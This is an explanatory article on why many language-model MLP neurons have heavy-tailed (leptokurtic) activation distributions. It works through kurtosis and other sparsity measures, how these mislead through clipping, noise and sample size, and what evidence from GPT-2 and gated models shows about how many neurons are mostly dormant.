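# Leptokurtic activation distributions in language model neurons: why many neurons are mostly dormant and fire only in narrow contexts

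## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does its activation distribution show?

Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model and the main one tested in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or about 348,000 in total.

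A neuron takes a single value, its activation, on each token. Its activation distribution is the distribution of those values over a large sample of text. Many neurons stay near a resting value on most tokens and respond strongly on a few. Their distributions are leptokurtic, meaning they have heavy tails, and rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. How many neurons fit this description depends on the model, where in the layer activations are measured, and the threshold for counting a neuron as active, so the claim that most neurons are dormant should be tested before anyone relies on it.

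### One token through an MLP layer

The vector for a token works as a running total. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. For the GPT-2 family, an older series of OpenAI models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP's share of the work as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

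Here x is the token's vector after a normalisation step. Each row of the matrix W_in holds one neuron's input weights. The layer multiplies the row with x entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large when x and the row point in similar directions and near zero when they are nearly perpendicular. The layer then adds the neuron's bias, a constant from b_in, to get the neuron's pre-activation. If the bias is strongly negative, the pre-activation is above zero only when x closely matches the input weights.

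Next, the layer applies a fixed nonlinear function, σ, to produce the neuron's activation. The matching column of W_out holds the neuron's output weights. The layer multiplies each neuron's column by its activation, sums the results with the constant vector b_out, and adds the total to the residual stream. So the input weights and bias determine when a neuron responds, and the output weights determine how its response affects later computation, including the final step that turns the residual stream vector into next-token probabilities.

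Suppose, for example, that a neuron's input weights match medical text and its bias is −3. On an ordinary token, the dot product of the weights and the input is 0.5, so the pre-activation is −2.5 and the activation is practically zero. On a token in the middle of a clinical abstract, the dot product is 5, so the pre-activation is 2 and the layer adds about twice the neuron's output column to the residual stream.

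The main reason to study individual neurons is that the function σ acts on each one separately. Without σ, W_in and W_out would combine into a single matrix, and there would be no more reason to study one set of directions inside the layer than any other.

Early transformers used ReLU for σ, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. GELU's output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, with a minimum of about −0.17 in between. Swish is a similar function that multiplies z by a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its minimum is about −0.28. All three functions take a single weighted sum as input, and only their positive outputs can be large. Pre-activations of −8 and −4, for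 example, both give activations of approximately zero.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current open models use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its nonlinear function with two matrices whose outputs the layer multiplies together. A neuron in such a layer has two sets of input weights and therefore two weighted sums: a gate value g, which goes through the nonlinear function, and a linear value u, which does not. In the version with Swish, SwiGLU, the activation is

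a = Swish(g) · u

The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, to keep the comparison fair. When the models filled in missing text, the log-perplexity, a measure of error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. The GELU version, GEGLU, did about as well at 1.633. Shazeer had no theory of why this works and put it down to "divine benevolence", but the design spread. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

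For activation distributions the important change is that u has no floor. A few values show the effect:

| Gate value g | Linear value u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 |

When the gate is open, the activation takes the sign of u and can be large in either direction. A strongly negative activation is also a response, in which the layer subtracts the output column from the residual stream instead of adding it. Each end of the range is a pole of the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a made-up example in which the gate weights match contexts where a verb should come next, and the linear input weights and output weights both match the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the residual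 stream further towards "review" if it already leans that way, and further away if it leans away. When no verb is due, the gate stays shut and the neuron has very little effect.

In the rows with a gate value of −1, a small activation gets through with its sign reversed. This would not happen with ReLU, although Swish and GELU are often treated as smoothed versions of it. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the difference matters. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so which sign of a gated neuron's activation counts as "positive" is arbitrary. A longer tail on the negative side therefore has no meaning of its own in these models, whereas in an ungated GELU model the side of the tail matters a good deal.

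When the gate value g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product of g and u. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive from this that large positive activations occur for inputs along the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors, and large negative ones for inputs along their difference. They checked this prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found rough agreement. The sum and difference are nearly at right angles, so one gated neuron acts as two detectors for almost unrelated directions that share an output column. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split every neuron by sign and treat it as two units. They describe the large activations as divided about equally between positive and negative, but the histogram they print covers only one neuron, in layer 22, so it can only illustrate the pattern.

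### From single values to a distribution

To obtain an activation distribution, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the neuron's value at every token. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large public text collection. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so a full record would contain nearly ten trillion numbers. Researchers can instead store running totals of each neuron's values and their powers to compute the usual summary statistics, and counts in bins to draw a histogram.

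A neuron's distribution can look quite different depending on whether it is measured before or after the activation function. Gurnee and colleagues took their statistics from the pre-activation, before GELU compresses negative values toward zero, while Shabalin and Piotrowski's histogram shows the activation itself. A gated neuron has two weighted sums that could be measured before the multiplication.

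Two neurons can have very different distributions of pre-activation values. One might have a bell-shaped histogram, where typical tokens give moderate values on either side of the average and there is no clear boundary between "on" and "off". If the distribution is Gaussian, only about 57 tokens in 100 million give values more than five standard deviations from the mean. The other might have a narrow peak slightly below zero, where the neuron rests, and a thin tail of tokens extending far to the right.

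Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons that respond to the same tokens in every copy. They found that between 1 and 5 percent of neurons do, and called these universal. Universal neurons typically have a large negative bias, and their pre-activations have a low average and a long right tail, so the pre-activations are usually negative but occasionally very positive. The pre-activations of the remaining neurons, the great majority, usually look Gaussian. This is some evidence against the idea that nearly all neurons are mostly dormant and fire only in narrow contexts, although the study covered small models without gating.

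An activation distribution pools tokens from every context and discards their order. It shows how often and how strongly a neuron responds, but not what it responds to. To find that out, a researcher has to read the passages that produced the extreme values. The distribution also contains no information about other neurons. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) gives an example from a GELU model in which, across 500,000 tokens, one neuron fired on 11.3 percent and another on 78.3 percent. If the two were independent, they would have fired together on about 44,200 tokens, but they did so on only 18,259. Their separate histograms could not reveal this relationship.

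### Mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis

Four statistics describe most of a distribution's shape. The mean is the average value, which lies close to the resting value for a neuron that rarely responds. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance from the mean in the same units as the neuron's activation.

Skewness indicates which side of a distribution has the longer tail. It is the average of the cubed distances between each token's activation and the mean, measured in standard deviations. Cubing preserves the sign, so skewness is positive when the long tail is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Equally heavy tails cancel, so a gated neuron with both large positive and large negative activations can have a skewness near zero even though its distribution is far from a bell curve.

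Kurtosis uses the fourth power of the same distances, so the sign disappears and both tails count. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, which makes the Gaussian's value 0, and a distribution with positive excess kurtosis is leptokurtic. Papers differ on whether they subtract the 3. Gurnee and colleagues don't, so the kurtosis of about 3 they report for ordinary neurons is an excess kurtosis of about 0.

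A hypothetical neuron that outputs 0 on 999 tokens and 10 on one has an excess kurtosis of about 995. The active token lies more than 31 standard deviations above the mean and accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance. If the neuron reached only 5 on that token, the excess kurtosis would be the same, because the token's distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both halve. For an on-off neuron like this one, excess kurtosis depends only on how often the neuron is active. An on-off neuron active on half of all tokens would have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

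Many descriptions of kurtosis say that it measures how peaked a distribution is. The reading goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson, who introduced the measure, as *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application to Identification* recounts, to describe how flat the top of a distribution is compared with a Gaussian. It still turns up in interpretability research, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside such networks. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, explain high kurtosis as "sharply peaked with heavy tails". (Their distribution is also a different one, over the vocabulary items that a neuron's weights favour, where an activation distribution runs over the tokens of a text.)

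Kurtosis averages the fourth power of each activation's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so values near the mean have little effect on it. The fourth power is about 0.06 for an activation half a standard deviation from the mean and 10,000 for one ten standard deviations away. Even a flat-topped distribution becomes strongly leptokurtic if one value in a thousand comes from a sufficiently heavy-tailed source. High excess kurtosis is therefore good evidence of outliers but weak evidence that the neuron is quiet between them. Showing that also requires the firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds a stated threshold. High excess kurtosis also does not prove that the neuron has learned anything. The product of two independent zero-mean Gaussian values has an excess kurtosis of 6, so the gated design can produce a heavy tail from ordinary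 inputs.

### Terms for what a neuron responds to

Researchers are interested in the shape of the distribution largely because it may hint at what the neuron represents. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. They may still be related, because a person reading the passages that activate the neuron most strongly can miss what they have in common.

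Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but polysemanticity can also occur without it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A network with fewer features than neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if its features lay along directions that each involve several neurons.

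A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on a model's activations. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry, unlike a neuron, will have a single meaning. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

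Researchers usually check whether a neuron matters to the output by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average and rerunning the model to see what changes. The choice between zero and the average makes little difference if the neuron rests near zero, but matters more if it doesn't. Avrahamy and colleagues ablate only part of a neuron, removing a single direction from its weights to test which of its responses disappear and which survive.

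## How is a heavy tail measured, and when does the number mislead?

The excess kurtosis of about 995 for a neuron that is active on one token in a thousand follows from a short calculation. Let a neuron output 1 with probability p and 0 with probability q = 1 − p, since the height of the response makes no difference. The mean is p, so an active token lies a distance q above the mean and a silent one a distance p below it. Averaging the second and fourth powers of those distances gives

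variance = pq² + qp² = pq

fourth moment = pq⁴ + qp⁴ = pq(1 − 3pq)

Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the variance and subtracting 3 leaves

excess kurtosis = 1/(pq) − 6 = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

This comes to about 5 at a firing rate of 10 percent, 95 at 1 percent and 995 at 0.1 percent. It is negative between roughly 21 and 79 percent. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so a neuron that is on for all but one token in a thousand also scores 995. So even in this ideal case, you can't tell from the number alone that a neuron is usually off.

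The score rises mostly at low firing rates. It climbs by only 7 points as the rate falls from one half to one tenth, then by 990 as the rate falls to one thousandth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures on on-off data and saw the same pattern, with kurtosis rising little until the data were already quite sparse. Their formula for kurtosis is slightly different. It divides the sum of the fourth powers by the square of the sum of the squares, without subtracting the mean or adjusting for the number of values. Duplicating every data point therefore halves their measure, a fault that excess kurtosis does not share, but both measures rise mostly once the data are already sparse.

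### A response on top of noise

A real neuron's pre-activation varies even when nothing it responds to is present, because the residual stream differs from token to token. A simple model adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a response of height a that occurs with probability p.

The fourth cumulant makes the sum easy to handle. It is the fourth moment about the mean minus three times the squared variance, and excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Cumulants of independent quantities add up, and a Gaussian's fourth cumulant is zero. The noise therefore contributes nothing to the top of the fraction and only enlarges the bottom:

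excess kurtosis = a⁴pq(1 − 6pq) / (1 + a²pq)²

For responses ten times as high as the noise's standard deviation, the results are:

| Firing rate p | Share of variance due to the responses | Excess kurtosis without noise | Excess kurtosis with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 95 | 23.5 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 995 | 8.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9,995 | 1.0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 99,995 | 0.1 |

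With noise, kurtosis first rises as the responses become rarer, then falls almost to zero. Each value in the last column is the noiseless kurtosis multiplied by the square of the responses' share of the variance. When the responses are rare enough to supply only a thousandth of the variance, that factor is about one in a million, which more than cancels the growth in the noiseless kurtosis.

Excess kurtosis peaks at pq = 1/(a² + 12), where it equals a⁴/(4(a² + 6)), or roughly a²/4 when a is large. The highest possible score is 23.6 for a = 10 but only 5.0 for a = 5, so a neuron whose responses are five standard deviations above its noise cannot score as strongly leptokurtic, however rarely it fires. Two very different neurons can also have the same score, one on each side of the peak. For a = 10, a neuron that responds on 0.1 percent of tokens and one that responds on 6.2 percent both have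 an excess kurtosis of 8.2.

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with using kurtosis to search for specialised neurons. The neuron's excess kurtosis is only 0.1, even though it is clearly specialised. In 100 million tokens it would produce about a thousand responses at ten standard deviations, a level that Gaussian noise would essentially never reach.

The opposite error is also possible, because a neuron that is never dormant can have a heavy tail. Suppose a neuron's values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary prose, which makes up 90 percent of the sample, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 on computer code, which makes up the rest. The neuron has no resting state and no distinct response in either kind of text, yet the combined values have an excess kurtosis of about 13. The heavy tail does reflect a difference between contexts, but the figure would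 change with a different mixture of prose and code.

### Clipping a bell curve

If a neuron has not specialised in anything and its pre-activations are Gaussian, as Gurnee and colleagues found for most neurons in GPT-2, the excess kurtosis of those pre-activations is 0. ReLU then sets all negative values to zero and leaves a tail on the positive side. How heavy that tail is depends on the neuron's average pre-activation, and so largely on its bias.

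The pre-activations in the table have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a gated neuron, whose output is the ReLU of the pre-activation multiplied by a second, independent Gaussian value with mean zero. I used a ReLU in the gate to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Mean pre-activation | Tokens above zero | Excess kurtosis after ReLU | Excess kurtosis after gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.4 | 15 |
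| −1 | 16% | 20 | 68 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 189 | 576 |

None of these neurons detects anything in particular. Their input weights could be random, and a negative bias alone raises the score from 2.4 to 189. An on-off neuron with the same firing rate of 2.3 percent would score only 39, even if it responded only to one concept. The clipped Gaussian scores higher because its responses vary in size. Most are barely above zero, and a few much larger ones account for nearly all of the sum of fourth powers.

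A heavy tail measured after the activation function therefore needs a baseline. A reasonable one is the score of a Gaussian passed through the model's own activation function, with its mean set to give the same firing rate. GELU and Swish give somewhat different values from ReLU, but like ReLU they squash one side of the bell curve and leave the other mostly unchanged.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Many of these cells fire slowly for most images and fast for a few, and their firing rates often have a roughly exponential tail. One explanation is that the brain has settled on an efficient code, since an exponential distribution carries the most information for a given average rate if there is no noise. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, prefer a simpler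 explanation. A cell sums many inputs, so its total input is typically Gaussian, and a noisy threshold turns the upper end of that Gaussian into an approximately exponential tail. Their account also fits the cells that are not exponential, which made up 26 of the 41 in one sample. The shape alone is therefore weak evidence that the cells are organised for efficiency, and the same is true of neurons in a language model.

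Kurtosis figures from before and after the activation function are therefore not comparable. The same neuron on the same tokens can have an excess kurtosis of 0 before the function and 189 after it. The high values that Gurnee and colleagues report for their universal neurons come from pre-activations, so clipping cannot have produced them. They count a neuron as active when its pre-activation is above zero. A neuron whose pre-activations are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 would then count as dormant on almost 98 percent of tokens, despite having no heavy tail. For a gated neuron, kurtosis is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured on the gate value, the linear value or their product.

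### Sample size and single tokens

The formulas above describe a neuron's true distribution, but a researcher has only a sample, and its size limits how high the measured kurtosis can be. Among n tokens, excess kurtosis is highest when one token has an extreme value and all the others are identical. This is the on-off neuron again with p = 1/n, so the maximum is n − 5 + 1/(n − 1), or roughly n. For 1,000 tokens it is 995. A neuron that scores 995 on such a sample might fire on one token in a thousand, or it might fire on one in a million and the sample happened to include one of them. If the sample contains none of the neuron's rare tokens, the result measures only the neuron's background noise.

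One token can also dominate a very large sample. In a million tokens of Gaussian noise, raising one value to 100 standard deviations increases the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 98, and raising it to 1,000 increases the excess kurtosis to about 250,000. The cause may be a corrupted character or a tokeniser quirk, and kurtosis alone is not enough to distinguish either from a concept that the neuron has learned.

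Recurring outliers are worse because a larger sample does not dilute them. The first token of a passage is a common source, since attention has no earlier text to draw on there and the residual stream can take unusual values. If a researcher cuts the text into passages of 1,024 tokens, and a neuron with otherwise Gaussian values reaches 100 standard deviations on each first token, its excess kurtosis is about 840 for any amount of text. Such a neuron does fire rarely and in a narrow context, but that context is a position in the passage, unrelated to the text's content. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of neurons whose activations vary with a token's place in the passage. Computing kurtosis with and without the first tokens is an easy way to catch the problem.

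A small sample can make a heavy-tailed distribution look light-tailed, because it seldom contains enough of the tail to estimate it. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, calculated excess kurtosis across the responses of 66 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. It averaged 2.2 for striped patterns and 3.0 for natural images, but fell to −0.7 and −0.6 with groups of only ten neurons. These groups imitated recordings made one neuron at a time, but they showed by resampling that the drop came from the number of neurons.

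If the chance of exceeding a value x falls no faster than x⁻⁴, the average fourth power is infinite, and the measured kurtosis tends to keep growing with the sample size. Comparing the kurtosis of a quarter, half and all of the data can reveal this growth. Another option is to estimate how fast the tail decays. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports such an estimate, the Pareto tail index, alongside kurtosis for neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. It also reports medians as well as means, which is useful when the two differ. Across single neurons, the mean kurtosis was 3.50 and the median was 1.88, because a few very heavy-tailed neurons raised the mean.

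### One neuron over many tokens, or many neurons on one token

The values so far have mostly come from one neuron on many tokens, so they measure lifetime sparseness. Lehky and colleagues used the same formula to measure population sparseness, which concerns many neurons at one moment. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response*, which describes a simulated visual system, applies the formula both ways and calls the result "selectivity" for one neuron over all images and "sparseness" for all neurons on one image. In a paper, "the kurtosis of the activations" may refer to either measure.

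Two imaginary layers of 10,000 neurons show why the difference matters. In each, exactly 1 percent of all activations are nonzero. In layer A, every neuron fires on its own random 1 percent of tokens. In layer B, the same 100 neurons fire equally strongly on every token and the rest never fire. On a typical token, both layers have about 100 active neurons and an excess kurtosis across neurons of about 95. A researcher who counted nonzero activations, or looked at one token at a time, could not tell the layers apart.

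Over time, every neuron in layer A is mostly dormant and has a lifetime excess kurtosis of 95. Layer B has 9,900 dead neurons and 100 constant ones, and because none of them varies, their lifetime kurtosis is undefined. A finding that "only 1 percent of the layer is active at a time" is therefore no evidence that individual neurons fire in narrow contexts. The reverse inference also fails. If all 10,000 neurons fired together on the same 1 percent of tokens, each would have a heavy tail, but the layer would be entirely on or entirely off for any given token.

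Lehky and colleagues built graded versions of layers A and B, with 100 simulated neurons and 10,000 stimuli. In the first version, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, and in the second, every stimulus activated the same set. Population sparseness was 1.705 in both. To tell them apart, the researchers correlated the responses of all the neurons to one stimulus with their responses to another, and averaged this over every pair of stimuli. The average correlation is 0 for the first version and 1 for the second, which they call pseudosparse. In recordings from several areas of monkey cortex it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, closer to the second version. Based on their modelling, they attributed these high correlations mainly to differences in spontaneous activity, which make some neurons consistently more active than others whatever the animal sees.

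Rolls and Treves seem to report the opposite. For 29 inferior temporal neurons and 20 images, lifetime and population sparseness were almost identical, at 0.77 each on their index, as expected if neurons respond independently. The average correlation between two neurons' responses was only 0.05. Both results can hold for the same cells because the two groups correlated different things. Rolls and Treves compared pairs of neurons across images, so a neuron's overall firing level did not affect the correlation, and for population sparseness they used firing rates rescaled to the same average for every neuron. Lehky and colleagues compared pairs of images across neurons, where a constant difference between busy and quiet neurons raises every correlation.

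Neurons in language models also differ in their resting values and in the size of their fluctuations, so a heavy tail across a layer may only mean that a few neurons always have large activations. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, which studies a model of color vision, reports lifetime kurtosis, population kurtosis, and dispersal. Dispersal is calculated by sorting the units' standard deviations and dividing each by the largest. If a few units carry most of the variance, the sorted values drop off steeply.

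### What other measures pick up

Kurtosis can fail in both directions, so the next table shows how the alternatives behave on the earlier noisy neuron with responses of height 10 and on a neuron that produces only noise.

| Measure | Noise only | Responds on 1 token in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 23.5 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Skewness | 0 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
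| Firing rate, threshold 5 | 0.00003% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Treves–Rolls index | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Quantile ratio | 4.6 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

Only the firing rate still identifies the rarest responder, because the threshold of 5 falls between the noise and the responses. With a threshold of 0, all four neurons would appear to fire on about half of all tokens. With a threshold of 3, noise alone would exceed it on 0.13 percent of tokens and obscure a response that occurs on 0.001 percent. There is no standard threshold. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a unit as active only after more than four spikes, while Gurnee and colleagues use a threshold of zero. Firing rates with different thresholds are as hard to compare as kurtosis values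 measured before and after the activation function. A firing rate also doesn't measure how strong the responses are.

Skewness has a sign, so it can distinguish a neuron that is on for one token in a thousand from one that is off for one in a thousand. The two have the same kurtosis, but their skewness is about +32 and −32. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses skewness to measure lifetime sparseness, calculating it from a model's predictions of how neurons in monkeys respond to 1.2 million images. Skewness is a poor choice for gated neurons in a language model, because tails on the two sides cancel. It is more informative when reported with kurtosis. An on-off neuron's excess kurtosis equals its squared skewness minus 2, the lowest value possible for that skewness, so a much higher kurtosis suggests that the responses vary in size or that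 there is a second tail.

The Treves–Rolls index, which Rolls and Treves use in their review, is the square of the average response divided by the average squared response. For an on-off neuron it equals p, the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on, so low values mean sparse. Other papers reverse the scale so that high values mean sparse. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* subtracts the index from 1 for the units of an artificial network, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* also rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The index depends only on the mean and the variance, so two neurons with very different tails can have the same value.

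The index also depends heavily on where zero is. Rolls and Treves describe a cell that fired about 20 times a second without a stimulus. Its index was 0.69 on the raw firing rates, which indicates broad tuning, but 0.19 after they subtracted the resting rate, which indicates a fairly selective cell. Language model activations can also be negative. Gaussian noise with a mean of zero gets an index of 0, the same as a perfectly sparse neuron, because its positive and negative values cancel in the average. The figures in the table use absolute values to avoid this problem.

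The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, compares the sorted values with a perfectly equal distribution. Hurley and Rickard recommend it because it alone met all six of their criteria for a sparsity measure. Moving part of a large value to a smaller one or adding the same positive amount to every value should lower the measure. Making one value grow without limit or adding zeros to the data should raise it. Rescaling or duplicating the data should leave it unchanged.

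These criteria suit signals in which zero means "nothing" better than they suit neurons. A neuron that rests at −0.1 and one that rests at 0 may respond to exactly the same tokens, and a shift of the whole distribution doesn't make either one less sparse. Excess kurtosis ignores such shifts and so fails the second criterion, which is arguably an advantage. The Gini index also gives a lot of weight to the many small values. In the table it rises only from 0.41 to 0.42 when the neuron responds strongly on one token in a thousand. For a noiseless on-off neuron that fires on a fraction p of tokens, it equals 1 − p, so firing rates of 1 percent and 0.001 percent give 0.99 and 0.99999, both close to the top of the scale.

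L-kurtosis is an alternative to kurtosis that avoids fourth powers. It is a ratio, and its numerator uses the values of four randomly drawn tokens, sorted from x₁, the lowest, to x₄, the highest. The numerator is a quarter of the average of x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁, which is large when the extremes lie far outside the middle pair. The denominator is half the average gap between two random tokens. L-kurtosis always lies between −0.25 and 1, with a Gaussian scoring 0.12 and an on-off neuron scoring 1 − 5pq. It is also resistant to outliers. The single token at 1,000 standard deviations that pushed excess kurtosis from 0 to 250,000 moves L-kurtosis only from 0.123 to 0.124. This is useful if the token is a glitch, but misleading if it is the neuron's one genuine response, because that response then has almost no effect on the score.

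A quantile ratio has the same trade-off, but the trade-off is explicit. The version in the table divides the distance from the median to the 99.9th percentile by the distance from the median to the 75th, which gives 4.6 for a Gaussian. Responses that occur on fewer than one token in a thousand have little effect on it, so the choice of percentile also sets how rare a response can be before it stops affecting the ratio much. Hurley and Rickard include a related measure based on the narrowest range that holds a chosen share of the data. However, they divide that range by the distance between the lowest and highest values, so one extreme value can still change the result.

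Each of these measures reduces the distribution to one number, whereas a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis shows its shape. A Gaussian appears as a downward-opening parabola, an exponential tail as a straight line, and a separate response as a second hump. *Sustained Firing of Model Central Auditory Neurons Yields a Discriminative Spectro-temporal Representation* plots the responses of simulated hearing neurons this way, alongside a Gaussian for reference, to bring out differences in the tails. For the neuron that responds on one token in 100,000, a sample of 100 million tokens would put about a thousand of them in a hump around 10. The hump would be about 100,000 times lower than the main peak, too small to see on an ordinary axis but visible on a logarithmic one, with an empty stretch between the two. The same kind of plot would show a clipped Gaussian as a smooth slope away from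 zero, and the single corrupted token as a lone mark at the far edge.

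## How many neurons are mostly dormant?

People call a neuron dormant if it never activates, if it activates on only a small share of tokens or, more loosely, if its distribution has a heavy tail. A neuron can meet the first condition but not the last. For example, a ReLU neuron with Gaussian pre-activations whose mean is six standard deviations below zero has about a 2 percent chance of activating at all over 20 million tokens. A researcher would almost certainly class it as dead, but its pre-activations have no heavy tail, since their excess kurtosis is 0.

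There is no single figure for the share of dormant neurons. In small GPT-2 models, heavy tails appear to be the exception. In OPT, an older family of models from Meta, dead neurons make up much of some early layers, but the later layers have none. For the gated models that now dominate, the available figures are mostly averages over whole layers, which don't show how many individual neurons are dormant.

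### Heavy tails in GPT-2

The best evidence on the shape of the activation distributions comes from Gurnee and colleagues' search for universal neurons, which respond to the same tokens in every copy of a model.

The researchers had five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, which both use GELU. For each neuron in the first copy, they correlated its activations with those of every neuron in a second copy, over 100 million tokens from the Pile, and kept the highest correlation. They repeated this with the other three copies and averaged the four results. They excluded padding, newlines and the marker that opens each passage, so unusual values on that marker could not produce a match.

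With 98,304 candidates in each copy of GPT2-medium, a neuron will find a fairly good match somewhere even if no other copy has a real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same search over random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. A mixture contains the same information as the layer, but no single neuron keeps its identity. The difference between the two searches is the neuron's excess correlation:

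excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that this cutoff has no principled basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons passed, which is 1.27 percent, although the published figure is 1.23. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, another small GELU model, and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that universal neurons may become scarcer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT2-small have the same number of layers and neurons.

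Universal neurons typically have the strongly negative biases and long right tails described in the first section, and they fire less often than other neurons in their layer. Their pre-activations have very high skewness and kurtosis, while those of other neurons usually have skewness and excess kurtosis near 0.

A neuron that is usually quiet and responds rarely but strongly should have a skewed, heavy-tailed activation distribution. This pattern is typical of a small group of neurons, about one in 80 in GPT2-medium and one in 24 in GPT2-small, and most of the others lack it. That is a serious problem for any general claim that most neurons in a language model are leptokurtic.

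Gurnee and colleagues counted universal neurons, so their figure doesn't measure how many neurons have heavy tails. A neuron can have a heavy tail without having a counterpart in the other copies of the model, and they don't report how many do. If all the universal neurons in GPT2-medium and one in ten of the others were heavy-tailed, the total would still be only about 11 percent.

The excess correlation may also favour heavy-tailed neurons. Correlation depends most on extreme values, so two neurons that share a few very strong responses can correlate well even if their activations differ on ordinary tokens. Random mixtures combine those responses with the activity of other neurons, which lowers the baseline. Part of the link between universality and heavy tails could therefore come from how the score is calculated. The observation that the other neurons usually look Gaussian would still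 hold.

A neuron with a Gaussian pre-activation can still be dormant in the other senses, since a neuron with a low mean or extremely rare responses can be mostly inactive without high kurtosis. The results are much stronger evidence against widespread heavy tails than against low firing rates.

Other neurons in GPT-2 are above zero on a very large share of tokens. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when they activate, they subtract from the residual stream much of the pattern they respond to. Most are in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't fully explain the relationship between frequent activation and opposing weights.

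### A similar result about a different vector

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports near-Gaussian neuron values in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer, gated model, and compares this result to that of Gurnee and colleagues. But the paper uses "neuron" to mean one entry of the hidden state, the vector that a layer passes to the next. These entries are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

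Those coordinates should look roughly Gaussian even if all the MLP neurons are heavy-tailed. Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from the neurons and attention heads in all the layers so far, and sums of many small contributions tend towards a Gaussian. Haider and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the kurtosis of the coordinates moved steadily closer to the Gaussian value in deeper layers, which fits this explanation.

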